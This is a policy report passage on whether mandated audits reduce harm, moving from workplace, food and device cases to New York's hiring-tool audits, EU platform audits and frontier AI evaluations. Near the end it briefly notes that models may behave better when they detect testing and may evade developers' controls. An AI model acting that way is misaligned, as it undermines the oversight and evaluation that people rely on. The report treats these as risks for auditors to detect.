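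## Whether mandated assessment reduces harm

Closer supervision can make assessors' reports more accurate, but accurate reports reduce harm only if someone acts on them. Issuing more certificates does not necessarily make reports more accurate or reduce harm. The steamboat law of 1838 produced certificates, but boilers kept exploding. In Gujarat, auditors' reports became more accurate and pollution then fell, mostly at plants that polluted enough to expect penalties from the regulator.

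Certificates are easy to count, and repeat checks can test whether reports are accurate. The effect of assessment on harm is harder to measure because firms that undergo assessment differ from those that don't, and because scrutiny changes what firms record.

### Injury figures that mislead

*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012) explains why simple comparisons can misjudge safety inspections. Inspectors often visit workplaces that have just had an accident, so inspected workplaces tend to have more injuries than others, which can make inspections look useless or even dangerous. Comparing a workplace before and after a visit can make inspections look more effective than they are, because an unusually bad year tends to be followed by a more normal one whether or not an inspector comes.

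Inspectors also tell firms to keep better records. In the late 1980s, OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator, fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping. Reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants then more than doubled, although the plants had probably not become more dangerous.

Voluntary schemes can also look effective because of how they select members. Suppose 100 firms with average injury rates adopt a safety programme that does nothing. Two years later, some will have fewer injuries by luck. If only those firms may join the scheme, all its members will have improved since adopting the programme. Levine used this example to explain why low injury rates in one of OSHA's voluntary schemes were not convincing evidence that it worked.

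The best way to find out whether mandated assessment reduces injuries is to choose at random which firms to assess. Where that isn't possible, researchers can compare how injuries change over time at similar assessed and unassessed firms. Either way, they need injury data that the assessment doesn't distort.

### Random inspections in California

From 1996 to 2006, California's safety regulator randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 others in the same industries and regions. They measured injuries using workers' compensation claims instead of the firms' own injury logs, because an inspection doesn't change a firm's incentives for recording claims.

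Injuries fell by 9.4 per cent at the inspected firms, compared with the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent. On those figures, the average injury became about 18 per cent cheaper, so the inspections may have prevented serious injuries in particular. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied. They found no clear effect on jobs, pay, sales or firm survival, although the estimate for sales was too imprecise to rule out a fall of about 8 per cent. Levine very roughly estimates that each inspection saved $230,000 in medical costs and lost earnings over five years.

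The US Department of Labor rated the study's evidence as moderate because it was not quite a randomised trial. The researchers didn't have the list from which the regulator had drawn its sample, so they built their own comparison group. Some firms in that group may have been on the inspectors' list but never inspected. This is a modest concern, since injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

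A bigger limitation for the debate about AI is that these inspectors worked for the state. They could order repairs and propose fines, and the firms neither chose nor paid them. The results are therefore more direct evidence for public inspectors, whom many sceptics prefer, than for private assessors. The results also depend on the quality of the rules being enforced. As Levine pointed out, inspections that enforced useless safety rules would have cost money without preventing injuries.

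### Certified safety systems

OHSAS 18001, an international standard for managing workplace safety since replaced by ISO 45001, is much closer to what sceptics of private assessment distrust. Private certifiers checked whether a company had the required processes and procedures, but did not require any particular injury rate.

*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combines certifiers' records from 1995 to 2016 with official injury data for American workplaces. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. After allowing for this difference, the paper estimates that certification reduced cases by a further 20 per cent.

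This is good evidence that checking management systems produces more than paperwork. But it can't fully separate the effect of the audit from the effect of deciding to seek one. A company that hires a determined safety manager may apply for a certificate and repair its machines in the same year. Employers also supply the official data, so a change in record-keeping could have pushed the estimate up or down.

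Evidence from Spain is less encouraging. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) compared 1,898 certified companies with 3,249 others. Certified companies had 54 minor accidents per 1,000 employees and the others had 62, a difference that could have been due to chance. Certified companies had a higher rate of fatal accidents, 0.59 per 1,000 employees against 0.05.

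Certification probably didn't cause any deaths. The researchers found that it was more common in dangerous industries, and their figures compare companies at one point in time, not before and after certification. The Spanish and American findings about who seeks certification can both be right, because a construction company may be safer than its competitors and still have more accidents than a bank.

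All these companies volunteered. A mandate also brings in firms whose managers want only the certificate, so it may reduce injuries by less than 20 per cent.

### Accounting quality after section 404

Researchers can use Section 404 to compare self-assessment with outside audit. They usually measure success by how often companies have to correct their accounts and how much of their reported profit looks artificial.

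Requiring small companies to assess their own financial controls, without an outside audit of those controls, seems to have reduced their risk of material errors. *Is SOX 404(A) management internal control reporting an effective alternative* examined companies worth less than $150 million. When the smaller ones first had to do these assessments, their risk fell by more than that of slightly larger companies already subject to the rules. Managers who had to sign a statement about their controls may have examined them properly for the first time.

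It is less clear whether the outside audit adds enough to justify its cost. Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, estimated that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. That is little more than half of the $719 million lost to weaker performance, the same study's estimate mentioned earlier. The losses arose because some exempt companies reported that faulty controls were sound.

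*Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers from the Internal Control Audit* found no decline in accounting quality after the SEC exempted low-revenue companies from this audit in 2020. The result can't be explained entirely by fewer audits leaving more errors undiscovered, because the study also checked for suspicious gaps between profits and cash, which can be calculated from the published accounts. Many of these companies may have had simple accounts in which an extra audit would find little.

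### The Ali Enterprises fire

On 20 August 2012, the Italian company RINA certified Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, to the SA8000 labour standard. A fire there on 11 September killed more than 250 people, many of them behind locked exits. Pakistan Today's *Inspectors certified factory as safe before disaster* reports that two inspectors had visited the factory in August, and that the standard covers nine areas, including child labour, minimum wages, and health and safety.

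The audit report described several safe emergency routes and enough firefighting equipment, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Complaint filed against Italian auditor for ignoring fatal flaws in garment factory* (2018). But doors were locked, escape routes were blocked and the only available extinguisher didn't work. The campaigners also allege that neither RINA nor its Pakistani subcontractor ever entered the building, which conflicts with the press report.

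RINA (2018) replied that the factory had met the standard at the time of the audit, about two months before the fire, and that conditions had changed since. That could explain locked doors, since a manager can lock a door in seconds, but it is a less convincing explanation for the illegally built floor that the campaigners describe. According to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Fire kills 286*, the organisation behind the standard concluded that the auditors had missed falsified documents and been refused access to parts of the factory. If they could not see the whole building, they had no basis for certifying its fire exits.

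The factory's main buyer, the German retailer KiK, had paid for repeated audits separate from RINA's, the last in December 2011. In *Factory Fire in Karachi* (2014), KiK said these had continued "until no fire safety findings were left". In 2020 a Karachi court ruled that the fire was arson, but that doesn't excuse the audits, because workers need to be able to get out however a fire starts.

The certificate's owners later made surprise safety visits compulsory in Pakistan and added detail on fire safety to the standard. Italy's official contact point for complaints about multinationals asked RINA to make a humanitarian gesture without admitting liability (Italian National Contact Point, *Italy*, 2020). RINA refused to let the contact point publish the conciliator's report, so outsiders still can't check much of what happened.

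### The Peanut Corporation of America outbreak

The Peanut Corporation of America supplied peanut paste to food manufacturers, including Kellogg. Salmonella from its products killed nine people and made hundreds ill in 2008 and 2009. In March 2008 an auditor from AIB International had given the company's plant in Blakely, Georgia, 910 points out of 1,000, a "superior" rating. A month later another audit company gave the plant 91 out of 100.

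Marler Blog's *Kellogg's Audits gave Peanut Corporation of America "an overall superior rating"* quotes Kellogg's account of the audits. Peanut Corporation paid for them to satisfy its customers, and they were meant to cover the plant's cleanliness, its condition and its compliance with federal manufacturing rules. Kellogg had also expected the auditor to look at the plant's own test results. In early 2008, seven tests had found salmonella, and the company had shipped the product after repeat tests came back negative.

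Both auditors noticed mould, maintenance problems and a risk of contamination, according to Food Engineering's *AIB claims mass media left out important information* (2009). They still awarded excellent scores. A score that adds up many small items can hide one lethal fault, because points for a tidy warehouse offset those lost for contaminated food. The plant also knew when AIB was coming. A former manager said staff cleaned it thoroughly only before the annual inspection and it was a mess again within weeks.

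Public inspectors did little better. Georgia's agriculture department visited in June and October 2008 and reported only minor violations or problems that the plant corrected on the spot. By contrast, according to barfblog's *Why would anyone brag about AIB?*, Nestlé inspected the company's plants in 2002 and 2006 and refused to buy from it. Nestlé had its own products to protect, much as the boiler insurers had their own money at stake.

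Quality Assurance Magazine defended the auditors, arguing that supplier audits were never intended to uncover fraud and that auditors can't demand documents. That describes their powers fairly, but buyers relied on the scores as if the auditors had looked for contamination.

Neither disaster can show how often certificates are wrong, because nobody writes reports on certified factories where no disaster happened. The disasters can only help identify what the auditors missed and why.

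### Devices approved first in Europe or America

Medical devices allow a rough comparison between private and public gatekeepers. In Europe, private notified bodies decide whether a high-risk device may go on sale, whereas in America a public regulator, the FDA, decides. *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes* (Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues, 2016) followed 309 heart, bone and nerve devices approved in Europe between 2005 and 2010. By 2016, 27 per cent of those approved first in Europe had had a safety alert or recall, compared with 14 per cent of those approved first in America. Adjusted for factors such as device type and company size, the rate was 2.9 times as high for devices approved first in Europe, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 6.2.

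The comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of using private assessors. At the time, European rules required a device to work as intended and be likely to be safe, while the FDA generally wanted evidence from clinical trials that a high-risk device was also effective. A public agency applying the European rules might have approved the same devices.

The two groups of devices also differed in that 103 of the 232 in the Europe-first group had not received American approval. Some might have failed the FDA's review, while the makers of others may never have applied. Only 11 devices in the America-first group had an alert or recall, so a few more would have changed its rate noticeably.

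Alerts are an imperfect measure of harm as well. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform* cites a British study in which manufacturers' safety notices rose from 62 in 2006 to 757 in 2010, while the regulator's own alerts stayed fairly steady. Most of that rise must have come from better reporting. Riskier devices are also recalled more often, however carefully regulators review them. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) found that American devices on the strictest approval route were recalled at 2.7 times the rate of those on an easier one, but this does not show that strict review makes devices dangerous.

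Strict assessment can also cause deaths that recall counts don't include, if patients wait for a device that would have helped them. TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts* reports that devices on the strictest American route typically reached the US three years after Europe.

### What separated success from failure

In California and Gujarat, assessors examined the hazard itself, such as a dangerous machine or the smoke in a chimney, and authorities could punish a firm for a bad result. Researchers could also measure the harm using data that the firm had not produced for the assessor. In Karachi and Georgia, auditors had only partial access, or relied on documents or on what they saw on a day the plant had prepared for. PIP's auditors also had an incomplete view, because the company hid its gel from them.

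Unannounced visits matter most when a firm has something to hide. OHSAS 18001 seems to have reduced injuries without them, probably because many of the firms using it wanted safer workplaces. A mandate also has to work for firms without that motivation.

Even an accurate assessment can fail to prevent harm if a poor rating has no consequences. Walmart's audit programme gave the Tazreen clothing factory in Bangladesh poor ratings, but the factory stayed open, and less than a year later, in November 2012, a fire killed at least 112 workers there. After the Rana Plaza building collapsed the following April, killing at least 1,134 people, clothing brands and unions signed a binding agreement on factory safety. According to Clean Clothes Campaign, which was involved in the agreement, the body running it hired its own engineers, published their reports and gave workers a way to complain. Unions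 twice took brands to arbitration over missed repairs and won large settlements. The agreement had most of the features that the failed audits lacked, but that doesn't prove it saved lives.

### Which conditions AI systems meet

| | Hiring software | Diagnostic software | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders measure the harm? | Partly, through shortlisting rates | Usually, through later diagnoses | Common harms yes, rare disasters no |
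| Can assessors arrive unexpectedly? | The AI Act requires no outside assessor | Yes, under medical device law | Only if the law or a contract gives them access |
| Does a bad result keep the product off the market? | Only if the provider or an authority acts | Yes, if the notified body refuses the certificate | Not under the AI Act's conformity rules |

Diagnostic software meets the conditions best. Hospitals could compare what the stroke software reported with what doctors later found, and researchers could repeat the California study by having authorities choose products at random for extra checks. If the checks reduced the share of missed strokes from 10 to 9 per cent, a study would need roughly 13,500 strokes in each group to have a good chance of detecting the change. Europe has more than a million strokes a year, so a study of that size is feasible if hospitals share their records.

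**Hiring software** could meet more of the conditions than it does now. An authority could test the CV sorter without visiting or warning the provider. It could send employers that use the software pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's age, then count how many from each age group are shortlisted. The provider couldn't prepare for the test, and the results wouldn't depend on its records. However, the test wouldn't show whether the software rejects good applicants of all ages, and a finding of bias would help applicants only if the authority then made the provider fix the software.

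General-purpose models are the hardest case, partly because a model can behave better when it detects that it is being tested, as the peanut plant did before its annual inspection. Assessors could instead measure how often harmful advice appears in a random sample of real conversations, with users' names removed. If the rate fell after audits became mandatory for some developers, and fell less at similar developers without the requirement, that would be reasonable evidence that the audits reduced harm.

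Counting incidents cannot show whether audits prevent a disaster that has never happened. Suppose audits halved the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 in 500 to 1 in 1,000. The chance of seeing no catastrophe over ten years would be 98 per cent without the audits and 99 per cent with them, so a decade without one would provide almost no evidence of whether the audits worked. Researchers would have to track more frequent warning signs, such as models evading their developers' controls in tests or in use, and assume that fewer of these mean a lower risk of catastrophe.

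## What the first AI audits have produced

Compulsory outside audits of AI began in July 2023, when New York City's Local Law 144 on hiring tools took effect. A month later, an EU law began requiring the largest online platforms to commission annual audits. Several frontier AI developers now also give outside evaluators access by agreement. These audits and evaluations have not yet produced data good enough to show whether they reduce harm from AI. But enough reports have been published, and enough are missing, to compare AI auditing with the older compliance industries.

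### New York's impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers to use an "automated employment decision tool" for jobs in the city unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer hires the auditor, posts a summary of the results on its website and tells candidates that it uses the tool.

The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group that the tool selects most often. If the CV sorter shortlists 120 of 400 men and 78 of 300 women, the selection rates are 30 and 26 per cent, so the impact ratio for women is 0.26 / 0.30, or about 0.87. If a tool only gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

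American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though it may have to defend itself under other laws.

Auditors calculate ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of these. They don't have to look at age or disability, so a CV sorter that marks down applicants over fifty could get a perfect result. Comparing scores with the median can also hide bias at the top of the ranking. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio is 1. But if the ten highest scorers are eight men and two women, and the employer interviews only those ten, a woman's chance of an interview is a quarter of a man's.

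*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the city's rules also leave auditors to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules do not even specify whether to audit the tool alone or the hiring process around it.

### Employers who decide that the law does not apply

A tool falls under the law only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, such as a recruiter's. Two employers could therefore use the same CV sorter and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool and need not tell anyone. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 experts and practitioners in the law's first months. Interviewees who knew how the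 city had drafted the law said that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied for a weaker definition.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023. The students searched as a job seeker would, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had posted both.

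The other 380 did not necessarily break the law. Some used no such tool, some may have notified candidates by email, and a few may have put the report where nobody would find it. Of the 26 employers that answered follow-up questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Outsiders cannot check, so researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Their sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell University graduates, and the figures might differ for shops or warehouses.

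This weakens the argument that a mandate guarantees demand for assessors. New York's employers decide for themselves whether they have to commission an audit, and few appear to have commissioned one. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for audit reports, and by November 2024 they had found 44, from 31 organisations, including software vendors that the law does not require to publish anything. Eleven firms had carried out the audits, and three of them produced more than half of the reports.

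Providers that exempt their own systems under the AI Act must still register them, so European authorities, unlike New York's, will have a list to check.

### Why an employer might hide an audit

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) sets a penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and every day of unlawful use counts separately. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. An employer that sees a 2 per cent chance of paying that much faces an expected cost of about $11,000. But if the employer publishes an impact ratio of 0.6, a rejected applicant or a federal regulator could use it as evidence in a far more expensive case, so a cautious lawyer might well advise the employer not to publish the ratio.

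Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for audits of tools the law covered and then declined to publish them. They also said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Yet only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, the rule's threshold. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios before the study began and did not reply when the researchers asked about it.

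The later collection looks much worse because 53 per cent of its 116 audits include at least one ratio below 0.8. There are more audits than reports because one report can cover several tools or jobs. Part of the difference arises because this figure counts every audit with any low ratio, and an audit that covers every combination of sex and ethnicity can contain 20 ratios or more. If the ratios were independent and each had a 2.3 per cent chance of falling below 0.8, as in the earlier study, about 38 per cent of such audits would include a low one. A single low ratio in a long table is therefore weak evidence of a biased tool, especially if the group is small.

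### Numbers with little behind them

Many applicants don't state their sex or ethnicity, so auditors have to leave them out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues found such gaps in 83 per cent of audits. In several, the applicants left out far outnumbered those counted.

To see how much this could matter, they calculated the range in which a group's true selection rate must lie. If a group has *n* known applicants, the tool selected *s* of them, and *x* applicants did not state their group, the rate lies between

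*s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

Suppose another 200 people applied through the CV sorter without stating their sex, and all of them were women. If the tool rejected them all, it shortlisted 78 of 500 women, or 15.6 per cent. If it shortlisted them all, the figure is 278 of 500, or 55.6 per cent. With the men's rate still at 30 per cent, the true impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.52 to 1.85, but the employer would publish 0.87.

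Gerchick and colleagues found that 70 per cent of the ratios they could test might really have been below 0.8 if everyone with missing data belonged to the same group, which is unlikely. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the share fell to 28 per cent. That is still too high for an employer to say that an audit has ruled out bias.

European auditors could have even less data, because EU law restricts the processing of information about ethnicity. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act allow firms that use AI systems, as well as those that provide them, to process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but many applicants will still choose not to state their ethnicity.

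Some audits used "test data" instead of data from real applicants. Auditors may do this if there is too little historical data, and 16 per cent of the reports relied on it. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. An audit of random numbers would be unlikely to find bias in any tool. Another auditor's test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

The rules also let employers pool their data with that of other employers that use the same tool. Reports posted by JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies seem to include results from the same analyses of the vendor HireVue's tools. Because pooling is allowed, this overlap isn't evidence of misconduct like that alleged at Delve. But employers set different cut-off scores, so a pooled figure does not show how any one of them treats its applicants.

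Auditors did not even calculate the impact ratio in the same way. They are supposed to divide by the highest rate, so no ratio should exceed 1, but 54 per cent of audits contained one that did. Auditors had disagreed about which groups to consider when choosing the comparison group. If they disagree about how to calculate a ratio, they are unlikely to agree on harder questions, such as whether a radiologist can realistically overrule stroke software.

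The summaries contain little of this information. One auditor declared that tools had "passed", including some for which it lacked demographic data on the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool.

### What the auditors were up against

The vendor usually holds the data an auditor needs, but the law imposes duties only on the employer. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that vendors cited trade secrets and non-disclosure agreements, and one auditor reported having to be "kind of aggressive" to get the data. Some clients had never recorded applicants' sex or ethnicity and took this as proof that their tools could not be biased. One client had no data on gender and assumed an even split because the national population is about half female. Some auditors guessed applicants' ethnicity from their names, which the rules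 prohibit.

The rules hardly mention how to choose a sample. An auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", as one interviewee put it. Nobody has shown that auditors did this, but it would be very hard to detect because the public sees only the totals.

The law requires auditors to be independent, which it defines mainly as having no financial stake in the employer or the tool. Some employers took this to mean that another of their own departments could do the audit. Many auditors audited existing clients, and some also sold advice on preparing for the audit, which two said paid better than auditing. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars financial auditors from selling many such services to their audit clients. In AI, some practitioners thought advice improved audits by improving the client's data, while others thought a real auditor should give none.

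Most interviewees supported the aims of Local Law 144, and several had seen it do some good. Clients had begun to document their tools, and employees outside the technical teams had begun to ask how their company used them. One interviewee saw the law as a flawed first attempt that would make later ones better.

So far, repeat audits show little sign of improvement. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports for 2023, but could find 2024 successors for only 13 of them. Almost all of the successors came from the same auditor and used the same type of data, and some seemed to reuse data from the same period. These auditors had few clients, no common standard and nobody to tell them when they were wrong, so they had little chance to become more competent with practice.

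### One problem or seventeen

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces Local Law 144. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), its head told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to enforce the law. The department relied mostly on complaints to find violations, and it had received few.

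The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, then tested the complaints system by calling the city's hotline, and published the results in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that three-quarters of the test calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that one caller was advised to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. A lack of complaints was therefore not evidence that employers were complying.

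The comptroller's staff also repeated some of the department's work, much as the engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated auditors' measurements. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, the data and how companies had posted the results. Some of these may turn out to be lawful, but the difference between the two counts is too large for that to explain all of it. Department staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

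All 32 companies had at least published an audit. The department drew them from lists that researchers and civil liberties campaigners had compiled, so it could not have found an employer that had ignored the law completely.

The department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited its limited resources. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Timko and Schmidt, whose employer sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, report that the department declined to research why complaints were so rare, to look for violations without waiting for a complaint, or to investigate everything the comptroller had found. Employers that publish nothing therefore still face little risk of enforcement.

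This may change under the department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the FTC. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money, more staff, and a new research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decision-making is one of its early priorities. WilmerHale, a law firm that defends companies in such cases, has reason to make enforcement sound imminent. New York City's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how these tools affect employees.

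Nobody knows whether Local Law 144 has made hiring fairer. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using its hiring software for New York jobs but still used it elsewhere. That complies with the law, but nobody audits the recruiters who replaced the software, and the change helps applicants only if those recruiters are less biased than the software was.

### Yearly audits of very large platforms

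The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, places its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 requires each of them to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks compliance with dozens of duties, including how the platform handles reports of illegal content, what it tells users about its recommendation algorithms, and whether it assesses and reduces "systemic risks", such as threats to elections or to children. The platform must give the auditor access to its data and premises.

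The rules on independence are much stricter than New York's. An auditor may not sell the platform other services related to the audit in the year before or after it, and must step down after ten consecutive years. Its fee can't depend on the result. But the platform still chooses and pays the auditor. The Big Four accountancy firms do much of the auditing. In the first round, EY audited Google and Meta, and KPMG audited TikTok. Holistic AI, one of the busiest auditors in New York, audited Wikipedia.

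For each duty, the auditor's conclusion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so high marks elsewhere can't offset a serious failing, as they did when the peanut plant scored 910 points out of 1,000. But a platform that fails on one duty gets the same overall opinion as one that fails on twenty. The audited platform then has a month to explain what it will do about each recommendation and why it rejects any. It must publish that explanation with the audit report. Facebook had no such obligation after its civil rights audit in 2020.

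There is still no agreement on what auditors should measure. The Digital Services Act requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against systemic risks, but an accountant has no obvious way to tell how much election interference a reasonable measure should prevent. Under the Commission's detailed rules, the platform gives the auditor the benchmarks it uses to check its own compliance, and in the first round auditors relied on the platforms' own definitions of vague terms. PwC similarly measured Facebook's privacy programme against Facebook's own standard. Under the Act, however, the benchmarks appear in a public report, so researchers and regulators can object to them.

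The first reports came out in November 2024, and the platforms that the EU designated first were due to publish their third round in November 2026. Three rounds allow a comparison over time, but a platform may look better in the third only because its auditor accepted an easier benchmark. Readers should therefore check whether the definitions changed before they compare the auditors' opinions.

The Commission can fine a platform up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover, a far more serious threat than New York's $1,500 a day. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Digital Services Act. The audits can't have prompted that investigation, because the Commission opened it two years earlier, before any audit report existed. They might still help the Commission decide what to investigate next.

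These audits have mattered more for AI since the 2026 amendments to the AI Act. If an AI system is part of a very large platform or search engine, assessment of the system now starts with the platform's own risk assessment, its measures to reduce the risks and the Article 37 audit, though the AI Office can still investigate afterwards. This spares the platform a second, overlapping examination of, say, a chatbot inside a search engine. But an auditor checking dozens of duties in a year may give that chatbot only a few pages, and would have to judge it by benchmarks the platform wrote for itself.

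### Four levels of assurance for frontier AI

Audits of frontier developers are at an earlier stage, and buyers can't easily tell what they are getting when a service is called an "audit". Brundage and colleagues propose to fix this with four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how confident an auditor can be in its conclusions.

At the lowest level, AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on what the developer provides and can draw conclusions mainly about particular systems. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best that current practice achieves and recommend it as the minimum for every frontier developer, which they define as one no more than a year behind the state of the art. At AAL-2, the auditor has more access to confidential information, relies less on the developer's statements and examines risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach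 this level soon. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out that the developer had deceived it about anything important.

Labels like these would have been useful in older industries. Surgeons and patients had no way to tell from PIP's certificates that TÜV Rheinland's audits could not rule out deception. A level printed on the report would also help readers distinguish a thorough examination from a brief one, as long as someone other than the auditor checked that the level was right.

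Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to chatbots. They want auditors to examine the whole company because a model can do harm before release, while only employees are using it. Auditors would therefore need access to the model's internal workings, training records, staff and minutes of safety decisions. Findings would expire automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer held, instead of lasting four or five years like certificates under the AI Act.

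If auditing each of ten developers took six specialists for each of the four kinds of risk, the world would need 240 specialists. That is a small profession, but nearly all of its members could instead work for the companies they audit.

### What evaluators may see and publish

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers of the most capable models to show that they meet their obligations under the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter, including some of these companies, agree to have independent external evaluators test those models. They can skip this if a model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe, or if they searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is understandable, but it weakens the duty when evaluators are scarce and gives reluctant developers little reason to help train more.

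The developers' own agreements with evaluators went further. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic (2026) announced in October that it had given six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, much the same access as its own staff. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. It can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

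OpenAI (2026) followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These terms improve on the confidential contracts that Brundage and colleagues described at the start of the year, but much depends on what counts as a narrow redaction. Three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, METR (2026) published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on how fast the company's models were improving. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That reason may well be sound, since publishing the evidence could add to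 the risk, but the public still has to trust METR's judgement on the points that mattered most.

METR was at least free to disclose how much was missing. It also said publicly that an earlier Anthropic risk report had understated the acceleration. Few assessors in this history have publicly faulted a company that was still giving them access. The comparison with bank examiners doesn't hold for control of access, because a bank can't turn its examiners away, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and agreed to admit them.

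### The audit duty in Illinois

The Illinois bill that AVERI endorsed became law in July 2026 as SB 315. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The requirement starts in 2028, so auditors have about eighteen months to prepare, roughly the time notified bodies need to train one new assessor. It is likely to cover only a handful of companies, because a developer must be both at the frontier and above the law's revenue threshold.

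The law should end one weakness of the current agreements, because a covered developer can't respond to a harsh report by giving up audits, though it could still hire a more lenient auditor the next year. The criteria auditors use will matter just as much. American laws on frontier AI rely heavily on developers' own safety frameworks. If auditors in Illinois mainly check whether a developer has followed its framework, developers will have a reason to make their promises vaguer, because a company that promises to run a specific test before every release can fail the audit, while one that promises to "consider appropriate testing" could hardly fail.

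### Old failures in new audits

| | New York hiring tools | Very large platforms in the EU | Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Impact ratios for sex, race and ethnicity | Dozens of legal duties, including systemic risks | What the developer and evaluator agree |
| Who chooses the auditor | The employer | The platform, within strict rules on conflicts | The developer |
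| What the public sees | A summary, if the employer posts one | The report and the platform's response | The evaluator's report, with redactions |
| Enforcement | Up to $1,500 a day, rarely used | Up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover | None in law |

New York's audits have the clearest criterion, an impact ratio that anyone can calculate, but they have the least effect. A bad ratio has no consequence under the law, much as Walmart's poor ratings of the Tazreen factory did not close it. The EU's platform audits are backed by penalties but lack agreed criteria. METR's staff at Anthropic probably have better access than either group of auditors, but they have no legal right to it.

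All of these arrangements make the mistake of letting the audited firm choose its auditor, although the EU has at least limited the resulting conflicts of interest. None includes routine backchecks, either. The closest is the comptroller's review in New York, which examined the regulator rather than the auditors and found 17 possible violations where the regulator had found one. A single repeat of the paperwork check uncovered that many, so repeating the auditors' calculations on the original data would be well worth the money.

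Employers in New York can also avoid an audit by deciding that the law doesn't cover them, which was mostly not a problem under the older mandates. A textile mill in Gujarat could bribe its auditor, but it couldn't hide that it was a textile mill. Whether an employer uses a "decision tool" depends on how its recruiters treat a score, which outsiders can't see. A city could require every employer that uses hiring software to file either an audit or a signed statement of why it doesn't need one. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a public archive of audits, partly because several employers had erased an old report by posting a new one at the same web address. Adding the signed statements to that archive would give inspectors a list of employers to visit and give employers a reason to think before they sign.
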